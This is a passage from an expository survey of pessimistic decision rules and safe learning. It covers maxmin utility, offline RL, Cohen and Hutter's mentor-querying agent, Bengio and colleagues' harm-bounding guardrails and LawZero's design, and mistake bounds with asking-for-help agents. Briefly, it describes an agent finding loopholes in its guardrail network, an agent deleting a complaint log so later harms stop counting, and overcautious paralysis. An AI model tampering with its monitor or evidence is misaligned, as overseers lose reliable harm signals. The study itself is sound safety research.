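| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
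| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $30 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $60 |

Most people prefer the red ticket to the black one, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability of black explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if they think the chance of black is below 1/3, and the second only if they think it is above 1/3. Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion.

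In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published a theory of choice that fits both preferences. The decision-maker has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action f that achieves

max over f of [ min over P in C of E_P(u(f)) ]

where u measures how good an outcome is and E_P is the expected value under the distribution P. The last column of the table applies this rule to the urn. The "worst case" here is the least favourable set of probabilities, which is different from the least favourable outcome. If the rule looked only at the worst outcome, every ticket would be worth $0.

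Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions acts as if following this rule with some set C. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, a black ticket and a yellow ticket are each worth $0 in the worst case, but tossing a coin to choose between them is worth $30, because it wins one time in three whatever the proportion of black to yellow.

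Defenders of ordinary expected utility reply that people should settle on one probability for each colour. Nothing favours black over yellow, so each should get 1/3, which makes the red and black tickets equally good. Ambiguity aversion can also waste money. Suppose someone holds a black ticket and a "red or yellow" ticket, and pays $1 to swap the black ticket for a red one and another $1 to swap the "red or yellow" ticket for a "black or yellow" one. Each pair always pays $90, so the person has spent $2 for nothing. Someone who applied the worst-case rule to both tickets together would refuse to swap, but an AI system that applied it to one decision at a time could make this mistake.

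A more serious problem is that the rule ignores how plausible each distribution is. An urn with no black balls is only one of 61 possible mixes, yet the rule values the black ticket at $0 because of that mix alone. The results therefore depend heavily on which distributions are in the set, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't specify which to include.

### Choosing from a fixed record

One way to decide what is plausible is to use the amount of data. Suppose a hospital has to choose a treatment from past records, which score each result from 0 to 1. Treatment A averaged 0.70 over 1,000 trials, and treatment B averaged 0.80 over 4. Going by the averages, B is better. A pessimistic rule subtracts a margin of one over the square root of the number of trials:

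A: 0.70 − 1/√1000 = 0.67
B: 0.80 − 1/√4 = 0.30

It therefore chooses A. If the trials are independent, the chance that an average exceeds the true value by more than this margin is at most 13.5%. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of how systems learn to act from fixed data, describes this approach as choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound.

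A system that can keep experimenting often adds the margin instead. This gives A a score of 0.73 and B a score of 1.30, so the system tries B. If B is worse than it looked, new results soon show this. A system with a fixed record gets no new results, so an error caused by a lucky average persists.

Lucky averages are almost certain when there are many options. Suppose the record also contains 100 treatments that doctors tried on four patients each, and that every one of them truly works half the time. The chance that at least one succeeded on all four patients is

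1 − (15/16)^100 = 99.8%

One of these treatments would almost certainly have the highest average, although A is better. The pessimistic rule scores a perfect record on four patients as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it still chooses A.

If each option's true value lies within its margin of its average, the pessimistic choice falls short of the best option by at most twice the best option's margin. This is because the chosen option is at least as good as its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. If A is best, the hospital loses at most 0.06 by following the rule, however little it knows about the other treatments. If B is best, the limit on the loss is 1.0, so the hospital has no guarantee.

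The same applies to a plan with many steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes an upper limit on error that grows with √(C/n), where n is the amount of data. C compares how often the plan would take an action in a situation with how often the record contains that combination, and it is the largest such ratio across all combinations. When C is 100, the same accuracy takes 100 times as much data as when C is 1. If the plan would use a combination that the record never contains, C is infinite and there is no limit on the error, unless the problem has some structure that lets the system generalise from other cases.

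Pessimism can also prevent a system from learning about the options it avoids. At an average of 0.80, treatment B would need 58 trials to overtake A, but a hospital that follows the pessimistic rule never gives B to anyone. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) and *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) study pessimism where the data are fixed. A system that acts in the world also needs some way to learn about options that the pessimistic rule rejects.

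### An agent that asks a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a pessimistic agent a mentor to ask. The agent is a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates its beliefs about a large collection of world-models. A world-model is a program that predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, given everything that has happened and the next action. The agent multiplies each model's probability by the probability the model gave to the latest observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities.
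2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they cover more than a share β of the posterior. With β = 0.95, Cohen and Hutter call the agent 95% pessimistic.
3. For each possible plan, it calculates the expected future reward under every model in this group and keeps the lowest figure. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It decides whether to ask the mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this beats the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random amount, or if that figure is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

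Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the mentor would earn 0.8, and the agent's worst-case figure is 0.5. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with a probability of 15%. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time, and that the agent's own plans end up at least as good as the mentor's. They can also be better. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. These results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long the learning takes. (A theorem by Plaut and colleagues, covered in the next section, also concerns learners that ask for help.)

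Their main safety theorem is about unprecedented events. Let μ be the true world-model, and let E be something that has never happened. Now imagine a model μ_E that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w(μ_E) is the prior probability of this model, meaning its probability before any data arrive, then the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action, is at least

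1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

The proof relies on μ_E being indistinguishable from μ until E happens. The agent therefore can't rule μ_E out, and if β is high enough, μ_E stays in the group of models it plans for. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either finds a plan with a better worst case or asks the mentor.

The theorem applies to any E that some program could detect within the computing limits of the agent's world-models, so it covers catastrophes that the designers never thought of. But β has to be extremely close to 1 for the guarantee to be useful. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a β of 95% gives a bound far below zero, which guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999999%.

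Cohen and Hutter point out that if the mentor chooses all the actions for a while before the agent takes over, the true model, μ, can become much more probable. This helps only partly, because μ_E and μ predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If the mentor's actions raise the probability of μ to 50%, but μ_E is a thousandth as probable as μ, a 99% guarantee still requires a β of 99.9995%.

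The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of disaster also avoids a new treatment until the mentor has tried it.

### A limit on the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same idea in a guardrail, which is software that blocks an agent's proposed action if the chance of harm is too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the right member's.

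Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail looks for a "cautious hypothesis", the theory with the highest value of

posterior probability × probability of harm

If the data are independent draws from one source, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. From then on, the cautious hypothesis gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true theory's. This follows because its posterior times its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory, while its posterior is no larger. The proof does not show how much data it takes to reach that point.

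An agent's data are usually not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any of the kept theories. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

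The agent from the earlier example, which manages a company's files, plans to delete a folder. This could cause someone to lose work for good. Three models of the company's backups fit what the agent has seen.

| Model | Posterior probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Backups are up to date | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Backups are a week old | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Backups have failed | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The average chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.054. The next table compares this average with the worst-case rules, for a guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm.

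| Rule | Chance of harm used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 5.4% | Block |
| Worst case, β = 0.85 | 1% | Allow |
| Worst case, β = 0.95 | 50% | Block |
| Cautious hypothesis | 50% | Block |

With β = 0.85, the pessimist is less cautious than someone who averages over the models. The two most probable models already cover 90% of the posterior, so the rule drops the possibility that the backups have failed, which accounts for more than nine tenths of the risk. Setting α to 0.2 has the same effect.

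The dropped models can hold almost 1 − β of the posterior, and the action could be certain to cause harm in all of them. A developer who wants to keep the chance of a disaster below one in a million therefore needs a β of at least 99.9999%, or the risk from the dropped models alone could exceed the limit. A guardrail could also calculate both figures and block an action if either is too high.

Worst-case rules are more useful when the posterior probabilities are wrong. Suppose the agent puts the chance of failed backups too low, at 6%, and gives the other models 64% and 30%. The average falls to 3.4% and the guardrail allows the deletion. With β = 0.95, the worst case is still 50%, because the two more probable models have a combined probability of only 94%.

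### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that pay, with random noise added to each pull. The machine explodes and ends the game if a single payout exceeds a limit, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely. The researchers ran 10,000 games of at most 25 pulls each.

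The agent favoured arms with high expected payouts, and a guardrail blocked any pull whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit. If it blocked all ten arms, the game ended. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93%. The limit on each action therefore has to be much stricter than the limit for the whole task.

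The guardrail based on the average prevented all explosions when the limit was low, but allowed many when it was higher. The α rule rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent, but it blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so explosions were rare and payouts low. The cautious hypothesis was about as restrictive as the α rule with α near 0. For values in between, the α rule performed much like the guardrail based on the average, sometimes with more explosions and lower payouts.

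A 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, but values near zero made the guardrail block almost everything. Larger values lacked this guarantee, and when a pull had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the danger.

The test favoured the average because the researchers drew each hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent assumed. The average was therefore well calibrated, and the prior had no errors for the worst-case rules to guard against. The experiment shows how much useful activity these rules can block, but it provides little evidence of how they compare with the average when the agent's prior is wrong.

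### What the theorems assume

All these theorems assume that the true model is among those the learner considers. If it is missing, more data may not help. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two biased coins. Suppose these land heads 60% and 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses of the fair coin, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten, which would make the learner more than 98% sure of one of the wrong coins. A 95% pessimist would then drop the other coin and plan for a single false model. With more tosses, the learner keeps swinging between near-certainty in one coin and near-certainty in the other.

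Adding models makes it more likely that the truth is included, but it also makes the posterior harder to calculate. The slot machine has 1,024 possible hidden lists with ten features and about 10^30 with a hundred. Cohen and Hutter's preferred collection contains essentially every model a computer could run, and they acknowledge that their agent is practical only with very simple models. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors. They warn that the network will make errors, and that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in it. Finding the group of theories that the α rule needs is much harder than estimating the posterior.

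The guardrail also has to recognise harm. Suppose the file agent learns about lost work from a log of complaints. Harm could mean that someone lost work, or that the log contains a complaint about lost work, and both theories fit the data equally well while the log is complete. If the agent then deletes the log, new data will favour the second theory, under which later losses don't count as harm. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories in its group until the log first fails. If tampering with the log is harmful under the correct theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

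### When every action looks dangerous

A common objection to pessimism is that it leads to paralysis. If the agent considers enough models, almost every action is disastrous in at least one of them, including doing nothing, since the folder it leaves alone might contain a virus. If every option has the same worst case, the rule gives no reason to choose one over another. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett, who found that planning for the worst possible result did more harm than good.

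Worst-case rules are more decisive than rules that require all models to agree. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares the two. Suppose a new treatment has a value of 0.9 under one plausible model and 0.4 under another, while the usual treatment has a value of 0.5 under both. A rule that requires one option to be at least as good under every model can't rank the treatments, but the worst-case rule chooses the usual one. An option chosen this way may still be unacceptable, because even the best worst case can be very bad.

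The simplest reply to the objection is to ignore implausible models. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimist can still act on any pattern that its data make more than 99% likely to be real, and that people often miss such patterns. This is a good defence of moderate pessimism, but not of the safety theorem, which may require a β of 99.9995% or more. At that level, the agent has to plan for many more strange possibilities.

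A mentor can reduce overcaution by showing that ordinary actions are safe. Suppose one model gives a 50% chance of disaster each time anyone archives a folder. After the mentor archives 20 folders without trouble, that model's probability relative to one that predicts no disasters falls by a factor of about a million. The agent can learn this without taking the risk itself. However, a model in which archiving becomes dangerous tomorrow fits the 20 cases perfectly, and only its low prior probability can keep it out of the group of plausible models. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest a mentor as a possible solution.

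### From theorem to guardrail

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build a guardrail of this general kind. Its planned system, Scientist AI, would predict the effects of actions without having goals of its own. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is to build a tool that companies can attach to existing models.

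*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design, which offers another reply to the paralysis objection. The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system answers with the chance if it abstains, so a danger that exists whatever the system does no longer blocks every action. The guardrail converts each chance p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the difference is above a threshold. If harm has a 2% chance with the answer and a 1.9% chance without it, the difference is only 0.05. If the answer raises the chance from 0.1% to 2%, the difference is 3.0.

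Log-odds measure relative increases, so a tiny added risk can score higher than a large one. Raising the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to the log-odds, while raising it from 10% to 50% adds only 2.2. A guardrail with a threshold of 3 would block an answer that causes the first increase and allow one that causes the second. A threshold below 2.2 would block both, but it would also block many answers that add almost no risk.

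The 2026 design also replaces the worst plausible theory with the average over all theories. A neural network estimates this average, and the guardrail leaves a margin for the network's errors. If the limit is 5% and the estimate may be off by two percentage points, the guardrail allows only actions with an estimate below 3%. The margin doesn't cover the possibility that the average itself is wrong because the data are incomplete.

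Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harms caused by honest mistakes due to missing data from their safety argument. Their theorem concerns the danger that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm, as if it had a hidden goal. They bound the probability of this by multiplying the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training increased it at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small but do not measure them for a real system.

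The design also requires a way to convert ordinary text into statements that separate "X is true" from "someone wrote X". The paper lists what this step must achieve but gives no algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test core parts of Scientist AI at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments have since committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero's work. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed concept papers and an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own activations, but no results from a working guardrail.

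## Learning from mistakes in theory, and mistakes that cannot be undone

The last premise in the argument that mistakes are tolerable is that a system repeats fewer of them as it gains experience. A short proof shows that, under favourable conditions, a learner makes very few mistakes in total.

Suppose a hospital measures a protein in patients' blood on a scale from 1 to 1,023. Patients have a certain disease exactly when their reading is above an unknown cut-off. The cut-off could be any whole number from 0 to 1,023, which gives 1,024 candidate rules. A program predicts whether each patient is ill, and a definitive examination then shows whether the prediction was right.

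The halving algorithm predicts whatever the majority of the remaining rules predict, then discards every rule that was wrong. If the first patient has a reading of 512, half the rules predict disease and half do not, so the program picks either answer. If it is wrong, 512 rules remain. In general, the program makes a mistake only when at least half of the remaining rules are wrong, so each mistake at least halves their number. One rule is perfect and always survives, so after M mistakes

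1,024 / 2^M ≥ 1
M ≤ 10

The program therefore makes at most ten mistakes, no matter how many patients it sees or in what order they arrive. Doubling the number of candidate rules raises this limit by only one. The algorithm is still a standard tool in proofs. For example, *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it in an argument about models that reason in steps.

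### How many mistakes are unavoidable

The number of candidate rules can make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 known people carries a rare gene, and each candidate rule names a different person as the carrier. A program that answers "no" for everyone until it is wrong makes only one mistake, because that mistake identifies the carrier.

The Littlestone dimension measures the difficulty as the number of mistakes an opponent can force, whatever the learner does. The opponent picks each case, waits for the prediction and declares it wrong, but must always leave at least one candidate rule that fits all the declared answers. In the protein example, the opponent can pick the middle of the remaining range ten times, so the dimension is 10. In the gene example it is 1. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) explains that Nick Littlestone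 proved in the 1980s that the best learner makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case.

The dimension can be infinite even for simple rules. If the cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1, the opponent can halve the range forever. But real patients do not arrive in the worst possible order. If their readings are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after t patients the gap around the true cut-off has an average width of at most 2/(t + 1). Only a reading inside that gap can cause a mistake, so the expected number of mistakes over a million patients is below 30.

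### When no rule is perfect

In the earlier example of 1,000 look-alike patients, even the best rule was wrong 200 times. The halving algorithm would discard every rule at its first error and soon have none left. A more forgiving method gives each rule a weight of 1, halves the weight each time the rule is wrong, and predicts whatever the rules with most of the weight predict. When the program makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was on wrong rules, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If the best of 1,024 rules makes k mistakes, its weight ends at (1/2)^k. This can't exceed the total, so

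(1/2)^k ≤ 1,024 × (3/4)^M

With k = 5, the program makes at most 36 mistakes. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the lowest achievable limit for any k, using a generalised Littlestone dimension.

Regret is the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of a comparison policy, here the best single rule in hindsight. In this example it is at most 36 − 5 = 31. For long runs, a learner does better by adjusting the weights more gently and following a rule drawn at random according to its weight. With N rules and T cases, its expected regret is then at most

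√(T ln N / 2)

For 1,024 rules, this is 186 mistakes over 10,000 cases and 1,862 over a million, so the average falls from 1.9% to 0.19% of cases. *Tree Learning* (2023) gives a similar result in terms of the Littlestone dimension d. The best achievable regret grows at least as fast as √(Td), and a known algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of that.

A learner with low regret can still make many mistakes. If the best rule is wrong for 20% of patients, a learner with almost no regret is also wrong for about 20% of them.

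### What the guarantees require

The learner has to find out when it was wrong, but it may not need the full answer. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that average regret can still fall to zero under weaker feedback, where the learner knows whether it made a mistake. However, the upper bound on regret includes the square root of the number of possible answers, and that number can be very large for a system that writes text.

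The limit of ten mistakes also depends on the correct rule staying the same. If the hospital buys a new machine that adds 50 to every reading, the correct cut-off changes, and the halving algorithm may already have discarded it. A program that knows about the change can start again with all 1,024 rules, but it may then make ten more mistakes. If the machine changed every month, the program could make 120 mistakes a year and never improve. The regret guarantee would still hold, but it would be of little use, since no fixed rule would do well across all the machines.

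Finally, the candidate rules have to include a good one, just as the candidate models in the worst-case methods had to include the true one. If the disease depends on age as well as the protein, no cut-off on the protein alone will be reliable.

### The price of never being wrong

Ten mistakes are acceptable only if none of them is too harmful. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that may say "I don't know" but may never give a wrong answer. For rules without randomness, the simplest method is to answer only when all remaining rules agree. Each time the learner says "I don't know", it finds out the right answer and discards at least one rule. With 1,024 rules, it therefore says "I don't know" at most 1,023 times.

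The protein example can reach this limit. Suppose patients arrive with readings of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and none of them is ill. For the first patient, only the rule with a cut-off of 0 predicts disease, but the learner still says "I don't know" because the rules disagree. The examination then rules out only that cut-off. The same happens with each later patient, so the learner says "I don't know" to all 1,023. The halving algorithm would make at most one mistake on the same patients, because it would follow the large majority of rules that predict no disease.

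Knowing more about the problem can greatly reduce how often a learner says "I don't know". Li, Littman and Walsh describe a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars, a learner that memorised the result for every possible group might say "I don't know" 1,024 times. One that kept track of the 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker would say it at most 89 times.

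A learner has to answer "I don't know" more often when outcomes are random. To estimate a biased coin's chance of landing heads to within 5 percentage points, with 95% certainty, the method outputs "I don't know" 738 times. A learner that estimates probabilities of disease faces this problem for every kind of patient.

Allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of times a learner must say "I don't know". Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* gives a method that follows the majority if fewer than 32 of the 1,024 rules disagree with it, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" removes at least 32 rules, so there are at most 32 before the first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, and the learner can avoid another by saying "I don't know" whenever the remaining rules disagree. The total is at most about 64 "I don't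 know" answers, and adjusting the threshold as rules are removed reduces it to about 45.

The best number of mistakes to allow depends on the stakes. The table gives the highest possible total loss for 1,024 rules if each "I don't know" has a loss of 1.

| Mistakes allowed | Most "I don't know" answers | Total loss if a mistake costs 20 | Total loss if a mistake costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
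| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 45 | 65 | 1,000,045 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 2,000,030 |
| 10 | 0 | 200 | 10,000,000 |

Avoiding all mistakes is the worst of these policies if a mistake is 20 times as bad as an abstention, but by far the best if a mistake is a million times as bad. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) extends the Littlestone dimension to learners that may both abstain and make a limited number of mistakes.

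### When caution blocks learning

In either framework, the learner sees the right answer even after it says "I don't know". The lender in the earlier examples gets no such feedback when it refuses an applicant. Li, Littman and Walsh mention a related model called apple tasting, in which the learner gets feedback after only one of the two possible predictions. Someone who rejects an apple without tasting it does not learn whether it was good.

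Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of loans are repaid. It makes ten trial loans to each new group of applicants and keeps lending only if at least eight borrowers repay. If 90% of a group would repay, the lender has a 7% chance of seeing fewer than eight repayments and refusing the whole group. If only 70% would repay, the group has a 38% chance of passing the trial.

With 100 groups of each kind, the lender would wrongly refuse about 7 groups and wrongly accept about 38. Further loans to the wrongly accepted groups reveal those errors, but the lender gets no further data on the groups it refused, so its loan records don't show which refusals were mistakes. After a few years, most of its remaining errors are therefore likely to be refusals.

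The usual remedy is to take a small risk deliberately. If 1,000 people from a refused group apply each year and the lender approves 5% of them at random, it makes 50 loans a year. About 45 of those borrowers would repay if the group's true repayment rate is 90%, and about 35 if it is 70%, so one year of data is usually enough to distinguish the two rates.

A learner can also get stuck without being cautious. Li, Littman and Walsh describe an agent that repeatedly chooses among three routes. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a simple formula to what it has seen. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other routes, so the agent takes the middle one forever, even though the top route costs 12. An agent that tracked what it could deduce from its data would find that the top route's cost was still unknown, and would try it.

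Trial loans and new routes are good ways to learn because the possible loss is small and the learner can carry on afterwards. Trying an action to see whether it causes a disaster risks a large loss, and the learner may not be able to carry on.

### Small risks that add up

An irreversible mistake is an error whose harm cannot be repaired, so nothing learned from it can make it good. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. The chance that it completes 1,000 steps without one is

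0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

An agent with an average success rate of 99.9% per step will probably cause a catastrophe within 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely, the risk per step must be no more than about 1 in 100,000. For a million steps, the limit is about 1 in 100 million.

Learning can reduce the risk at each step, but the risk has to fall quickly. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 10% and falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. The risk is 1% at step 10 and 0.1% at step 100, but the chance of getting through a million steps without a catastrophe is only 24%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk falls in proportion to 1/t², the chance of never causing a catastrophe is 84%. In both cases, the agent makes mistakes ever more rarely, in line with the argument's last premise, but only in the second is it likely to avoid catastrophe in the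 long run.

Ordinary regret guarantees are too weak when mistakes cannot be undone. Regret that grows with the square root of the number of steps allows about 1,000 extra mistakes in a million steps. That is only 0.1% of steps, but if a mistake is fatal, the run ends at the first one.

### An agent that can ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action and takes it. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs therefore gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether:

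μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Because the payoffs are multiplied, a single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero, so a good step can't make up for a fatal one as it could if the payoffs were added. Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

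Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that does not keep asking the mentor at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. To see why, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range consists of 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and a coin toss has decided which. The other action is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle.

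An agent acts a million times and asks 1,000 times, so it learns about at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. No single action is very dangerous, but there are so many that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The agent could solve this particular problem by asking once in each section. But the theorem allows the number of sections to grow with the length of the run. If that number stays well above the number of questions but well below the number of steps, the agent's chance of survival approaches zero.

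### How asking can become rare

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that asking can safely become rare if the mentor's policy comes from a known, learnable collection. The collection can be learnable because its Littlestone dimension is finite, for example, or because situations are random enough that an opponent cannot choose the hardest ones. The 10,000 coin tosses do not meet this condition, because learning about some sections would not help with the rest. A mentor whose action depends on a single cut-off would be much easier to learn from.

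The proof also relies on local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. This is not enough by itself, because the negative theorem holds even under this assumption. In the example with 10,000 sections, the wrong action's risk rises only gradually from the edge of each section, so advice does carry over to very similar situations. If x is the current situation, x′ is a past one and π is the mentor's policy, then

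|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Suppose a mentor has advised on an X-ray with a 3 mm spot, and the agent now sees one with a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, following the old advice reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01.

The agent gives weights to the candidate policies, much like the learner with 1,024 rules, and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times. At every step, it uses the weights to pick an action, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If there is none, it asks the mentor. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the check for similar situations limits the harm from each one.

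*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. The table applies the paper's formulas to situations described by a single measurement, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
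| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

The agent makes more mistakes in the longer run, but the harm per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. The omitted factors can increase the number of mistakes and the total risk tenfold or more, so the table shows the trend, not what a real agent would achieve.

The trend is much weaker when a situation takes more measurements to describe. With n measurements, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls only as fast as

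T^(−1/(2n + 2))

With ten measurements, the agent would still ask for advice on 43% of steps after 100 million steps, and reaching 1% would take 10^44 steps. It needs so many because it relies on past advice from situations close to each new one, and the number of situations to cover grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest giving the agent earlier data so that it has less to ask about.

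### Testing the assumptions

The proof depends on local generalisation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that without it, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to fail in the long run, even if the mentor's policy is simple. Suppose the mentor takes a different action in one of 10,000 sections, and any departure from the mentor's policy is fatal. An agent that asks about 1,000 sections has only a 10% chance of finding that section. If it doesn't, it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake within a million steps.

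Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how one describes a situation. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, two X-rays with spots of 2.9 and 3.1 mm are not really similar, even though the numbers are close. The proof requires only that a suitable description exists, but the agent still has to measure distances under it perfectly. In effect, the agent needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has. The pathology study described earlier found that the size of a change in the images can be a poor guide to whether a model does worse. A distance that tracks appearance rather than danger would make the agent ask at the wrong times.

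The mentor is another weak point, because the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per step has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely, but only a 37% chance of completing 100,000. An agent with no regret would do no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell respond that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to build the system. This is sensible advice, but it means that the theorem can guarantee a safe agent only where a safe mentor already exists.

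The proof also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy. A doctor whose advice about the same scan changes at the end of a long shift breaks this assumption. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves a limit on regret for a learner that copies an imperfect demonstrator and never sees its own rewards. The limit is tighter the closer the demonstrator is to perfect. But this regret is calculated by adding up bounded rewards, so the limit doesn't rule out a single fatal error.

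An agent can sometimes do better than its mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which an agent eventually earns the best possible reward with a mentor's help, even if the mentor does not always take the best action. The mentor must take only safe actions and must sometimes take the best one, and the result assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world.

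To be useful, an agent must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that must do both in a world where actions can have permanent effects. In their example, an agent must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and without help it can only guess. Some definitions of regret would count an agent that chose wrongly as a success, because every action is equally good once the agent is trapped. Their definition compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes its own choices, so the trapped agent has almost the highest possible regret. They prove that the agent's average regret still falls to zero, under much the same assumptions as before.

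### Learning without a mentor

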